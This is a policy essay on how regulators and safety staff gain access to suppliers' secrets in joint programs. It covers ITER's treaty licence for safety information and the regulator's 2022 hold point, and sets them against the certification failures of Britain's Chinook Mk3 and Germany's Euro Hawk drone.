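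Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, blamed years of argument between Airbus and France's Dassault Aviation over leadership and intellectual property. Carrer described it as a conflict over control of technology and the division of work, and neither writer ranked the causes.

Access to know-how caused distrust. In 2021 Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, asked French senators how his company would be protected if it handed over its existing knowledge and the governments then cancelled the program. The program did end, so his fear was reasonable, but Airbus could fairly reply that it was being asked to help pay for an aircraft it might not fully understand.

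Still, the dispute over leadership seems to have been the larger immediate cause. In late 2022 the companies agreed on terms for the next design phase, which Dassault said protected its know-how and confirmed it as the lead company for the fighter. But Airbus held both the German and the Spanish shares of the fighter, so Dassault led the work while holding only a third of it, and in 2025 Trappier was still demanding clearer authority to make decisions. Closed components might have protected Dassault's secrets, but they could not determine who would choose the suppliers or have the final say on the design.

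The two disputes were also connected, because a lead company usually learns more about its partners' work than they learn about its own. It writes many of the interface specifications and combines everyone's parts. Airbus therefore had reason to see Dassault's demand for control as also a demand to learn more about Airbus's work.

France left an earlier joint fighter project in 1985, and the other four countries went on to build the Eurofighter. Defense Industry Daily's *Eurofighter's Future* attributes the split to France's insistence on leading the industrial work and to disagreements over the aircraft's weight and its use on aircraft carriers. Requirements also differed in FCAS, where France needed a fighter that could land on a carrier and deliver French nuclear weapons, and Germany did not.

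After the fighter program ended, Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said the country could buy more F-35s from the United States, join GCAP, or back a new project led by Airbus. These options would give Germany very different access to the technology. The F-35 would come without its source code. An Airbus-led project would give Germany control of more of the design but would cost more to develop. Joining GCAP would mean negotiating for access with three countries that have already divided much of the work, and Carrer warned that admitting new partners would reopen the argument over industrial shares.

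## How ITER and its regulator see parts made by member states

Airbus and Dassault were still arguing over access to know-how years after the Franco-German fighter program began. ITER's members put their rules on such access into the project's founding treaty in 2006, four years before construction started. A nuclear regulator also oversees ITER. It has inspected factories in other member states and has refused to let a major stage of assembly begin.

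### How a part reaches ITER

The members pay for ITER mostly in kind. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the other six members 9.1%, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). Each member supplies its share through a Domestic Agency, a separate legal body with its own staff and budget that hires the manufacturers. The ITER Organization specifies each part and later has to accept it, assemble it with the other members' parts, and show that the result is safe.

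The agency and the ITER Organization first sign a Procurement Arrangement. Minihane's *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (2012) covers instruments that the United States would supply to measure ITER's plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion takes place. The US agency promised to follow French nuclear law throughout the work and to obtain any export licence it needed. ITER would credit the work towards the US contribution when the agency supplied evidence that it had reached each milestone. If ITER rejected a claim, the agency had 30 days to submit a recovery plan. ITER could therefore deny a government credit if a manufacturer would not release its test records.

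The ITER Organization would own the instruments once they had arrived and passed a first acceptance check, though the agency still had to repair or replace defective ones for up to two years. But owning an instrument does not entitle ITER to the secrets behind it, which the treaty covers separately in an annex on intellectual property.

### Who may use a background secret

Article 4.2 of the annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) leaves background property with its existing owner and sets out who else may use it.

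| Clause | What it covers | Who may benefit | What the supplier owes | Is safety a ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2 | Background property that is not confidential | ITER Organization and other members | A free, irrevocable licence | No |
| 4.2.3 | Background confidential information | ITER Organization | A free, irrevocable licence | Yes |
| 4.2.4 | Background confidential information | Other members, for public fusion research | Best efforts to sell a licence or the same item | No |
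| 4.2.5 | Both kinds | Other members, for commercial fusion | Best efforts to offer a licence or the part on reasonable terms | No |

Clauses 4.2.2, 4.2.3 and 4.2.4 all apply when someone needs the information to build or run ITER or to repair the part, or when the ITER Council, which includes all the members, decides before a public procurement that it is necessary. Only 4.2.3 also applies when the information is needed for safety and quality control, "as required by regulatory authorities".

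If the French regulator asks about a Korean manufacturer's process, Japan cannot use that request to justify reading the file. Some aircraft regulators have had to work without the right to ask such questions.

The clause gives the licence only to the ITER Organization. Article 14 requires ITER to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, and ITER's immunities as an international body do not reduce that duty. The regulator therefore puts its question to ITER, which can use its licence to answer. The clause sets no deadline for handing over documents. While 4.2.2 allows ITER to sub-license what it receives, 4.2.3 doesn't mention sub-licensing, so ITER probably could not pass a secret to one of its contractors without the owner's agreement.

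In return, the supplier gets some protection. Confidential information must be clearly marked and shared under a confidentiality arrangement, and ITER may use it only for the purposes in the clause. If the ITER Organization misuses the information, it must pay compensation for the damage. The treaty's general liability rule weakens this deterrent by treating compensation as an operating cost. The members fund those costs, so an injured member would probably help to pay its own damages. The promise of compensation also covers only misuse by the organization and does not mention leaks by the regulator, a gap that would matter to an AI lab that copied the clause.

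Every member except Euratom, the host, gained the right to withdraw once the treaty had been in force for ten years, but the licences a member has granted continue after it leaves.

### Where the right can fail

Article 20(5), which protects national export law, makes no exception for safety, so it can defeat clause 4.2.3. In practice, the agencies have to deal with export law part by part. The 2012 arrangement with the United States made the US agency responsible for obtaining licences, although the agency could not grant them itself. The arrangement also required the agency to apply any policy that the ITER Council approved on the advice of a working group on export control for transfers among the agencies and to ITER.

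Export law and trade secrets can affect the same document. When private companies began asking for ITER documents, ORNL (2024), the US national laboratory at Oak Ridge, listed intellectual property and export control among the questions it had to settle before sharing anything. Those companies wanted to learn from ITER, so this is not evidence of how the laboratory treats a safety request. ORNL's (2025) contract terms for ITER work have a category, "limited rights data", for privately funded data that contain trade secrets.

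If a member refused to hand over a file, the treaty would give ITER no quick way to make it comply. The two sides would first consult. Either could then ask the chair of the Council to mediate at a meeting, which must start within 30 days and finish within another 60. Arbitration would follow only if both sides agreed to it.

The treaty gives Euratom, as host, a veto over any Council decision on an Article 14 matter, so the other six members cannot outvote it to relax a safety requirement. This helps the regulator keep its standards, but it does not get the regulator missing documents. The regulator's strongest means of pressure is to withhold permission for the next stage of work.

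### The Management Assessor

The treaty gives one outsider, the Management Assessor, much broader access than clause 4.2.3 does. Under Article 18, the Council appoints an assessor every two years to judge whether ITER's management is sound, particularly whether it is effective and has the right number of staff. The assessor may not take instructions from any member and reports only to the Council.

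The assessor has full access to ITER's personnel, books and records, and decides which of them the job requires. Under NATO's need-to-know rule, an official or the document's holder makes that decision. ITER's members were evidently willing to let the assessor make it, provided the assessor followed ITER's rules on confidential business information and non-proliferation.

This is a useful but limited precedent for a safety reviewer. The assessor works from the ITER Organization's own records and gains no right to enter a Domestic Agency or a factory, so the assessor could not see a welding secret that never left the manufacturer.

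### From the regulator to the factory

The French regulator was called ASN until 2025, when it merged with the institute that supplied its technical experts and became ASNR. It holds the ITER Organization, as the nuclear operator, responsible for the safety of the whole facility, including parts whose manufacturers ITER did not choose.

The vacuum vessel shows how long the supply chain can be. This steel chamber, which weighs more than 5,000 tonnes, will contain the plasma and serve as the first barrier against a release of radioactive material. In *ITER* (2014), the regulator ASN traced the supply chain for the European sections from the ITER Organization to the European Domestic Agency, then to a consortium of Italian firms and the consortium's own suppliers in several countries. French rules require the ITER Organization to monitor all of them.

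On 19 December 2013, ASN's inspectors visited a plant in Monfalcone, Italy, in their first inspection of ITER work abroad. They checked how well ITER was supervising its contractors and whether the safety requirements had reached everyone in the contracting chain. They found departures from the requirements, which had not affected safety because manufacturing had not started. They concluded that ITER needed to monitor its subcontractors more closely, but praised its openness during the inspection.

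Two of ITER's own specialists had already made a five-day trip to South Korea that year to visit the Korean agency and Hyundai Heavy Industries, which was building other sections of the vessel (Arnoux, 2013, *Back from Korea with a "feeling of confidence"*). They read manufacturing documents and inspected the work at the shipyard. The trip was partly meant to prepare the Korean teams for similar visits from ASN.

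ASN's inspectors later spent two days at Hyundai examining sector 6, the first of the vessel's nine sectors due to reach France. They found no departures from the technical specifications and asked for no corrections, according to the ITER Organization's *Under constant scrutiny*. But sector 6 was one of several later found to have dimensions outside the permitted limits. Access to the factory and the manufacturer's cooperation did not guarantee that the inspectors would find the fault. They may have missed it because a two-day visit can check only a sample of the work, or the welding may have distorted the sector after they left.

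ITER has inspectors who are independent of the teams that design and build the machine. The ITER Organization employs them, but they check the organization itself as well as the agencies and manufacturers. The ITER Organization's *A mission to Korea* describes another visit to Hyundai, where the inspectors asked how the company was applying lessons from three finished sectors to the fourth.

Such visits are now routine. In 2025 the independent inspectors went to a maker of vessel parts in Italy, a supplier of cooling equipment in the United States and two subcontractors in India. They inspected the Russian agency and a Russian manufacturer remotely. ITER also audited the quality systems of all seven Domestic Agencies, in person in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States and remotely in Europe, India and Russia. A remote inspector depends more on what the host chooses to show, but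 ITER did not use remote audits only for difficult partners.

The inspectors judged compliance with the safety rules satisfactory overall, but they wanted better plans for supervising contractors and better records of who had done what. In its report on 2025, the regulator, ASNR, similarly found that ITER still had to improve the records of safety-important work and how well it responded to departures from specifications.

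Complete records can also be false. In December 2025, ASNR's inspectors examined how ITER had detected suspected fraud in the manufacture of some safety-important supports. Fraud prevention was also on the agenda for most of ITER's visits to foreign suppliers that year. A forged certificate can satisfy a safety authority's request for records, so a right of access is of little use without a way to check whether the records are true.

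### Why the regulator stopped assembly in 2022

ASN set several hold points for ITER's construction. It allowed ITER to pour the main concrete base in 2014 and to build a safety wall two years later. The next hold point covered assembly of the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped machine in which fusion will take place. ITER could not start welding the vessel's sectors together in the assembly pit until ASN agreed, because the weld would be very hard to undo.

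On 1 February 2021, ITER applied for release of the hold point. ASN (2022) refused in a letter dated 25 January 2022 and made seven criticisms. Perrier (2022), who headed ITER's safety department, grouped them under three subjects in *The next step in ITER licensing*.

One question was whether the concrete slab under the tokamak building could carry the load. The slab is about 120 metres long and 80 metres wide. ITER had kept changing the design, but its model of the slab did not include the resulting changes in weight. The model also did not account for a very severe earthquake or for the slab having already come away from some of its earthquake bearings.

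Radiation was another problem. ITER's maps of expected radiation levels did not show that it could adequately limit people's exposure. It expected more neutrons during operation than the design maximum, and it had not finished designing the shielding. Thicker shielding would protect workers but add weight, which could worsen the problem with the slab.

The remaining subject was how to weld the vessel. The first two sectors to arrive had the wrong dimensions, and ASN was not convinced that ITER's planned methods for welding them and checking the welds would work. It urged ITER not to do anything to the sectors that would make them harder to repair.

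Most of the seven criticisms concerned calculations that ITER had not yet done properly or designs that it had not finished, and none was about a member state withholding evidence. The vessel sectors came from a member, but the regulator, ASN, knew about their faults. Full access to suppliers' secrets would not have given ASN the slab calculations it wanted.

In its annual report for 2022, ASN criticized a lack of safety culture in ITER's handling of some manufacturing faults and stressed that ITER had to provide information openly, promptly and completely. This was the closest the regulator came to complaining about access to information, and the criticism was directed at ITER itself rather than its suppliers. An operator can delay giving information to a regulator even when its suppliers cooperate.

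Some of the safety evidence could not exist yet, because ITER will be the first machine of its kind. ITER told the regulator that it would struggle to prove in advance that every stage of operation would be safe. It proposed to make the case stage by stage, using measurements from early experiments to seek permission for later ones. In its report on 2024, ASN said this approach suited an experimental project, but warned that ITER might build the machine and then be unable to show that the next stage was safe.

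### Repairs and new rules for the vessel

Perrier hoped to give ASN the main answers by mid-2022, but the repairs took much longer. The heat of welding four segments together to make each vessel sector had distorted the edges where one sector would meet the next, so the automatic welding tools might not have fitted. ITER added metal to the edges and machined them back into shape. It also had to repair or replace thermal shields, the silver-coated panels that help keep the magnets cold, because corrosion had cracked some of the cooling pipes welded to them.

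By the end of 2025, ITER had repaired the edges of all the sectors delivered since 2022 and placed three of the nine in the assembly pit. It planned to apply again in 2026 for permission to weld them together.

On 14 April 2026, the regulator changed the rules that apply to the vessel by removing it from the French legal category of nuclear pressure equipment. That category was based on conventional reactors, in which high-pressure water puts the main strain on the vessel. In ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), the regulator accepted that electromagnetic forces mattered far more in ITER's case.

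The vessel is still under safety supervision. According to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026), it remains a Protection Important Component, the French term for equipment that prevents or limits nuclear harm. Within 12 months, ITER must list the safety requirements for each part of the vessel. It must also have an approved outside body check the manufacture, installation and repair of the parts to which those requirements apply.

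The decision gives ITER more freedom to set technical standards that fit a fusion machine, such as the largest acceptable flaw in a weld between sectors. But that limit must be strict enough to prevent a sudden break, and the welds matter more because much of the vessel will be hard to inspect once the machine is running. A manufacturer may therefore have to satisfy its own Domestic Agency, ITER's staff, the outside body and, on some visits, the regulator.

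### An example: a secret welding method

In this hypothetical case, the firm from the earlier example, which perfected a welding method on submarine hulls, wants to use it on a sector of ITER's vessel. The rules applied here are ITER's actual rules.

The firm must declare the method before it gets the contract. Grammatico (2013), who was a legal adviser at ITER, explained in *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* that a contractor could not start work and then announce that its reports contained trade secrets. It could change its declaration later only if ITER accepted its reason. This gives ITER time to object, or to ask for a different method, before manufacturing starts.

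During manufacture, inspectors can learn a lot about welds without seeing the firm's method. They can check the welders' qualifications, test sample joints until they break, and scan the finished welds for flaws. If the results are good, the regulator may never need to know the exact method.

Suppose the scans reveal small cracks. The regulator asks ITER what caused them and whether they will grow. The answer may depend on the welding temperature and speed, which the firm wants to protect. Clause 4.2.3 then applies, so the firm marks the file as confidential and gives it to ITER under a confidentiality arrangement. ITER's specialists can use it to answer the regulator and plan a repair, but they may not use it to help a partner state build its own reactor.

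A partner state that wanted the method for its own fusion research would have to ask the supplying member for a commercial licence under 4.2.4, and that member could offer finished parts instead.

Export law could stop the supplier from sending the file to France. If its government controls the export of submarine welding technology, the supplier needs a licence, and Article 20(5) protects a government that refuses to grant one. ITER could then try to satisfy the regulator another way, perhaps with more tests on sample welds or lower operating limits for the machine. If that failed, ITER would probably have to repair or replace the section.

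The supplier would delay the whole project by keeping its secret. The other members would then have good reason to press the supplier's government for a licence, even though none of them would be allowed to read the file.

### Test blanket modules

The members' interests conflict more sharply over test blanket modules. A fusion power plant will need to make its own tritium, a rare, radioactive form of hydrogen used as fuel. The modules are steel boxes containing lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons from the plasma strike it. ITER plans to install four in openings in the vessel and compare the results.

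Unlike most parts of ITER, the modules and their supporting equipment will remain the property of the members that supply them. *The ITER TBM Program* (Giancarli, 2025) lists one system from Europe, one from Europe and South Korea, one from Japan and one from China. Each is a small version of equipment that its owners want to use in their own future power plants, and each member has developed its own steel for it. The modules could therefore reveal much about who is ahead in the next stage of fusion.

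It isn't clear that clause 4.2.3 covers the modules automatically. The clause applies to secrets in items that a member has "provided to the ITER Organization", and a member could argue that it is only testing its own property at ITER. A 2007 presentation to FESAC, a committee that advises the US government on fusion, placed the modules outside the scope of the ITER Agreement and listed access to data and liability for damage among the unsettled questions.

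The members dealt with this through separate contracts. Griffith (2012) reported in *Legal framework for Test Blanket Modules converging* that in 2012 they negotiated a standard arrangement for ITER to use with each supplier. The ITER Organization's *Major step forward for Test Blanket Module Program* states that the arrangement covers intellectual property, liability and each side's responsibilities.

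The modules are subject to safety checks even though the members still own them. The ITER Organization is responsible for the modules' safety as well as their operation, according to *International teamwork paves the way for ITER Test Blanket Modules* by Fusion for Energy, the European Domestic Agency. Fusion for Energy and the Korean agency sent ITER nearly 40 documents, including engineering analyses and manufacturing studies, before a workshop to prepare for a design review planned for 2026. The United States, which now contributes only supporting research, had earlier given ITER a preliminary safety report on a module of its own.

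Some of the evidence can be fairly general. The special steels usually come with inspection certificates, which Europe requires for nuclear pressure equipment. A certificate can give a batch's composition and strength without explaining how the manufacturer made it. Once the modules are running, their sensors will send measurements to ITER's safety systems, which can respond to a dangerous reading without needing design details. Members may take used modules home to examine them, so a supplier could learn more from the experiment than its partners do.

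The members have been less willing to share with one another. Another presentation to FESAC (2007) warned that other ITER parties would not share their preparatory research, test facilities or results with the United States unless it shared something in return. The presentation was meant to make the case for American participation, which was a reason to stress what the United States would lose by staying out. Still, one would expect states that hope to build competing power plants to demand reciprocity. The same states could give safety documents to ITER without treating them as part of that exchange.

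### Has a member ever refused?

No ITER member is publicly known to have refused to give safety evidence to the ITER Organization or the French regulator, ASNR. This is fairly good evidence that open refusals are rare. ASNR publishes a letter after each inspection listing its criticisms and requests, so a refusal that obstructed an inspection would be hard to hide.

A supplier might also resist in ways that are harder to notice, such as delaying for months, sending an uninformative summary or claiming that it had never written the details down. ITER depends on all its members for parts and money, so it would have a strong reason to settle such a problem privately. It is unclear whether ITER has ever had to use the safety ground in clause 4.2.3 against an unwilling supplier. The clause may work well because suppliers accept it, or because nobody has yet asked for information that a government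 was determined to keep secret.

ITER's conditions also make disclosure easier, because the project is for peaceful purposes only and its members joined partly to learn from it. They might be far less cooperative about a part that contained military secrets.

The faults that delayed ITER are not evidence that secrecy made the machine less safe. ITER could measure the distorted edges of a vessel sector without knowing how the manufacturer had welded it, and could find cracks in a cooling pipe without access to trade secrets. Secrecy would have been to blame if a supplier had concealed such a fault or withheld information that ITER needed to repair it. The regulator does not accuse any member of doing either in its 2022 letter or its annual reports on ITER.

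## What happened when safety staff could not see a part

ITER's treaty gives the project a right to the suppliers' secrets that a regulator needs, and its hold points ensure that the regulator decides before the work that would be hardest to undo begins. Britain had neither safeguard when it ordered eight special Chinook helicopters from the American company Boeing in 1995. It paid for them, took delivery, and then could not show that they were safe to fly.

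Britain bought the Chinook from abroad rather than through a joint program. It had not helped to design the aircraft and had no seat on a board that could settle a dispute. But British airworthiness staff had the same problem as a safety authority in a joint program, because they had to judge software they had no agreed right to examine.

### The Chinooks that Britain could not certify

In July 1995 the Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should be fitted out for special forces, with a longer range, better navigation equipment and night-vision sensors. According to the National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), these eight, later called the Mk3, were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998.

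The new displays would not fit in the standard cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with fully digital cockpits, but the British program could not afford them, so the ministry chose a mix of the existing analogue instruments and new digital displays. No other Chinook had this combination.

A fault in the cockpit software could show a pilot in cloud the wrong height. To meet British defence standards, specialists had to analyse the code and its documentation, but the contract did not require this. The ministry had expected to argue that the cockpit was safe because it was similar to the Dutch one. That argument failed once the cockpit became a hybrid, because evidence about one arrangement of software and instruments may not hold for another.

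Boeing had delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met or exceeded the contract. The ministry would let crews fly them only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could rely entirely on the view outside. These limits make sense given the missing evidence, because a pilot who can see the ground does not have to trust the displays. But they also made the helicopters usable only for limited test flights.

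By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had indicated that it would let the ministry see some of the software data. The auditors warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the methods specialists use to confirm that a design is robust. An inspector with permission to read every line of a program may still be unable to verify it if the programmers did not write it with such checks in mind.

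### What the mistake cost, and who was to blame

The auditors estimated in 2004 that another £127 million would bring the helicopters roughly up to the standard of Britain's other Chinooks by mid-2007. The ministry's first repair project, called Fix to Field, went very slowly. In March 2007, when the ministry urgently needed more helicopters in Afghanistan, it cancelled the project and decided to convert the Mk3s to a standard similar to its ordinary Chinooks. It signed a $115 million contract with Boeing that December, according to WiredGov. The converted helicopters lost some of the special capability.

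In 2008 the National Audit Office put the total cost, including the original purchase, at £422 million, which was £163 million more than the first estimate. The software was one problem. Another was that the contract specified only 32 of the 100 features the ministry had listed as essential for the helicopters. The basic Chinook design supplied another 23. For most of the other 45, the ministry could find no record of why it had not ordered them.

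The National Audit Office noted in its press notice, *Ministry of Defence*, that Boeing had fulfilled its contract, and criticized the ministry for taking so long to get the helicopters into service. The Public Accounts Committee was harsher in *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (UK Parliament, 2009). The committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, said the ministry had made an "appalling decision" in buying the aircraft without securing access to the source code. The committee also found that the ministry had not consulted Boeing about the likely cost of the conversion, and that the ministry's estimate later rose by 70%.

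Keeping the Mk3s on the ground may have been the right decision, but it exposed soldiers to other dangers. The committee said that troops in Afghanistan had to manage with fewer helicopters and make more dangerous journeys by road. For special operations at night, crews flew ordinary Chinooks with extra equipment attached, which made the aircraft harder to fly and was a key airworthiness risk.

A poor contract caused most of the harm. The committee mentioned difficult commercial negotiations after delivery, so a supplier's wish to protect its software may have added to the delay. But there is no good evidence that Boeing or its suppliers refused a clear request for the code before Britain signed the contract. With the F-35, by contrast, the United States decided not to give the source code to any partner.

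The eight helicopters eventually entered service. In October 2025 the RAF was flying eight Chinook HC5s, its current name for the converted Mk3s, according to figures in UK Defence Journal.

### A warning about the next Chinook

Britain has since ordered 14 extended-range Chinooks, the H-47(ER), which are due to replace its oldest ones from 2027. In August 2025 the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority, which monitors the government's major projects, warned that certification could cause problems.

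The defence minister Luke Pollard explained the warning that October, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Chinook Helicopters* (2025). He said the schedule depended on the United States and Britain sharing information in time, that the US government had since made significant progress in releasing it, and that flight trials were on track for 2027. Final agreement with Britain's Military Aviation Authority would follow the trials, so on this timetable the helicopter would still be uncertified at the end of 2026.

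Pollard did not say which information had been slow to arrive or why. A minister answering questions about a risky project also has a reason to sound confident. Still, officials had identified the problem about two years before the trials, whereas in the 1990s the ministry found out too late that it needed more evidence. The new difficulty also comes from a government's release procedure. An official who must approve each of the transfers can delay a certificate for months without refusing any of them.

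### Germany's Euro Hawk

Germany had a more complicated version of the same problem with the Euro Hawk, a large drone that was to intercept radio and radar signals from altitudes of up to 18 kilometres. The American company Northrop Grumman built the aircraft, based on its Global Hawk, and the European company EADS developed the listening equipment, called ISIS. The two companies set up a joint company, EuroHawk GmbH, and Germany signed a contract with it in 2007. DW's *Chronicle* (2013) gives the contract's value as €430 million.

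The prototype flew to Germany in July 2011 with a temporary permit that allowed it to take off and land only in restricted airspace. To use it properly, the armed forces needed to fly it through the same airspace as civilian aircraft. On 14 May 2013 the defence ministry announced that it would not buy the four other drones it had planned, according to *The end of the German Euro Hawk programme*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW.

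The ministry blamed missing evidence. The drone's American permit was not valid in Germany, and the ministry said the American side had withheld documents describing the drone's technical specifications (Werkhäuser, 2013, *Euro Hawk drone debacle*). Without them, German officials could not prove the drone would be safe around civilian aircraft. DW reported that construction documents were missing for about 120 components. German military inspectors had reportedly complained about missing documents in 2009, before the drone had flown. By late 2011 the ministry expected certification to cost an extra €500–600 million, more than the original contract.

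The manufacturers disputed this. In a joint statement with Northrop Grumman and EADS, EuroHawk GmbH said that the full system had performed "flawlessly and safely" in every flight test. It said reports of excessive certification costs and flight control problems were inaccurate, and promised an affordable plan to address the safety concerns.

Successful test flights were some evidence that the drone worked but could not replace the documents. An aircraft may fly safely many times without encountering the rare combination of faults that a safety authority has to consider. The authority needs design records to learn much about such faults.

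### Why the documents were missing

Joachim Spatz, who represented the liberal FDP on the parliamentary inquiry, said in the FDP-Fraktion's *SPATZ* (2013) that the Americans had been unable to produce some of the papers and that American rules prevented them from passing on others. Producing the evidence afterwards would take a lot of time and money.

An export licence could have released the papers withheld under American rules. But if a document was never written, or was written to a standard that German inspectors cannot use, engineers have to redo the analysis. It is unclear how many of the missing papers belonged to each group, so the ministry's complaint that the Americans withheld documents may have been true of only some of them.

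A law firm that advised the ministry later in 2013 also considered whether the American documents for the Global Hawk were sufficient in quality and number for German certification. According to the German government's reply to questions from members of parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Weitere Verwendung der HALE-Drohne Euro Hawk* (2014), the firm advised against suing for damages because Germany would have had to prove its case and a court might have found it partly responsible. The contract was with EuroHawk GmbH, which had promised to deliver the drone but probably did not have enough money to pay damages. Germany could not claim from EADS or from Northrop Grumman, the American parent company that held the documents.

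American export controls also limited what German officials could show to other Germans. Only recipients named in an agreement could hold the controlled papers, and the list did not include the German parliament or the Federal Court of Auditors. The ministry had to get a one-time export licence from the US State Department before it could give them the papers, which the ministry classified as secret. OSW also reported that the contract let Northrop Grumman refuse to disclose information to third parties, and that the ministry had therefore restricted the auditors' access. The auditors were checking the ministry's spending and had no role in certifying the aircraft, but a safety authority not named in the agreement could have faced the same obstacle.

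### The missing collision-avoidance system

Even a complete set of documents would have left a serious gap. A drone has no pilot on board to see another aircraft and turn away, so it needs equipment that detects the danger and helps it avoid a collision. The press reported that the Euro Hawk had no automatic system for this.

DW reported that an EADS employee had warned in 2004 that the drone would need an anti-collision system, particularly for take-off and landing. Air traffic controllers and members of the German military gave similar warnings. Franz Josef Jung, who was defence minister when Germany signed the contract, later said that the contract had included such a system. There are three possible explanations, and none has much to do with secrecy. The manufacturers may have failed to deliver the system, the parties may have changed the requirement, or Jung may have been wrong and the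 ministry bought the aircraft without a device it had been told it needed.

### What the parliamentary inquiry found

A German parliamentary committee investigated the affair in the summer of 2013, shortly before a general election. Angelika Bauch of the Federal Court of Auditors told the committee that the ministry's project controls had not worked and that the ministry should have reassessed the program in 2011, according to Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*.

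Members of parliament drew different conclusions from the evidence when they debated the committee's report on 2 September, according to the official record, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 17/252* (2013). Markus Grübel, a Christian Democrat from the governing coalition, said the auditors had found the ministry naive in the negotiations before the contract because it had failed to recognize or properly assess the risks of certification. He blamed the Social Democrats and Greens, who had started the program, and said the inquiry had cleared the current minister, Thomas de Maizière. Rainer Arnold, a Social Democrat, replied that the contract had been sound and that de Maizière had ignored at least six documents about the problems. Jan van Aken of the Left Party, which had always opposed the drone, said both sides' criticisms of each other were correct.

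Spatz told parliament that Germany's most senior soldier, Harald Kujat, had warned in 2001 that the American position on releasing technology would matter, and that much needed to be done before an unmanned aircraft could fly in controlled airspace. According to Spatz, nobody resolved either problem at the time. Spatz was defending his own coalition's minister, but the warnings he quoted show that officials had identified both problems six years before Germany signed the contract.

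By the time the ministry's leaders learned of the difficulties, Spatz said, Germany had spent or committed 93% of the money. This left them little to gain from stopping early. They let tests of the listening equipment continue, hoping to use it on another aircraft. A hold point before the main contract that required a sample of the American documents and a plan for avoiding collisions would have exposed the problem while withdrawing was still cheap.

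Germany had spent about €681 million on developing and testing the drone and its listening equipment by 2017, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne „Triton“ durch die Bundeswehr* (2017), another government reply to members of parliament. It spent a further €23.6 million preparing for more test flights, then cancelled them. The figures include the listening equipment, so they overstate what Germany lost by failing to certify the aircraft.

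Secrecy contributed more to the Euro Hawk's failure than to the Chinook's, because American rules did restrict some of the evidence. But the larger mistake was probably signing a contract before finding out which documents existed and whether Germany could have them. The missing collision-avoidance system was a separate technical problem, which officials had also put off.

### How two related drones fared

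NATO bought five Block 40 Global Hawks, a newer version than the Block 20 the Euro Hawk was based on. Fourteen allies, including Germany, shared the cost, and the drones were to operate from Sicily. When Germany cancelled the Euro Hawk, OSW thought NATO's drones might have similar trouble getting into Italian airspace. But Italy's military airworthiness authority certified the NATO version in 2019, and the first one flew to Sicily that November.

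So a European authority could certify a Global Hawk, but this doesn't prove that Germany could have certified its own version, because the two aircraft differed and Italy was applying its own rules. It is also unclear how many of the design documents Italy saw. Even if a drone has a certificate of airworthiness, air traffic authorities can still confine it to reserved routes rather than let it mix freely with airliners.

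Germany's next attempt provides better evidence about access to documents. It considered buying Northrop Grumman's Triton, another relative of the Global Hawk, then in development for the US Navy. This time it investigated certification before agreeing to buy anything. In March 2015 it signed a planning agreement with the US Navy worth about $2 million. The Navy then gave the German military's aviation office the Navy's certification requirements and the evidence that the Triton met them. Germany also paid the company IABG about €650,000 to help with the assessment, which included comparing the two countries' rules.

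In June 2016 the German ministry, the US Navy, Northrop Grumman and Airbus signed a plan that set out each one's responsibilities for certifying the Triton drone and keeping it certified. Under the plan, the American military certification office would help. In 2017 the German government said that the Navy had supplied every available certification document, and judged that Germany would very likely be able to certify the drone.

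The members of parliament who asked the questions also wrote in their introduction that Northrop Grumman had promised to release documents that the American government had kept secret during the Euro Hawk program. Their own government said it did not confirm the statements in that introduction. There is therefore good evidence that the Navy released its papers, but only weak evidence that the company made this promise.

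Several things had changed since the Euro Hawk. Germany was dealing with the US Navy, which had a reason to produce the evidence because it needed to certify the Triton for its own use. A government agreement gave German officials direct contact with their American counterparts, while the Euro Hawk contract had put a joint company between them. The Triton had better protection against ice, lightning, hail and birds. Germany had also introduced a new approval procedure, meant partly for aircraft bought outside Europe, so its inspectors may not have needed exactly the same documents as before.

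The timing probably mattered most. Before a sale, the supplier can gain a customer by releasing documents, and the customer can leave if the documents are inadequate. After the customer has paid for most of the development, its threat to leave is much weaker. Germany's experience is not a proper test of this idea, however, because so many other things changed between the two programs.

Germany had access to the documents but still gave up on the Triton in January 2020. As of 2017, the US Navy and American authorities had not settled how the drone would detect and avoid other aircraft. The ministry doubted that the Triton could meet European airspace safety standards by 2025, and chose crewed business jets to carry new listening equipment instead. Because the documents had let it investigate the drone for a few million euros before committing to buy, Germany lost far less than it had on the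 Euro Hawk.

### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

In the helicopter and drone programs, safety staff knew they were missing something. It is more dangerous when the people handling a hazard do not know there is anything to ask about. This happened during the Second World War at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that under his need-to-know rule each person was to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Most workers at Oak Ridge therefore did not know they were making material for a bomb. The physicists who understood how that material behaved were at Los Alamos, New Mexico, more than 1,000 miles away.

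Enriched uranium can start a chain reaction if too much of it is in one place. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Water makes this easier because it slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235, the kind the plant was concentrating. A bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to sustain a reaction, but less than one kilogram of uranium-235 can be enough in water. The burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby, though there would be no atomic explosion.

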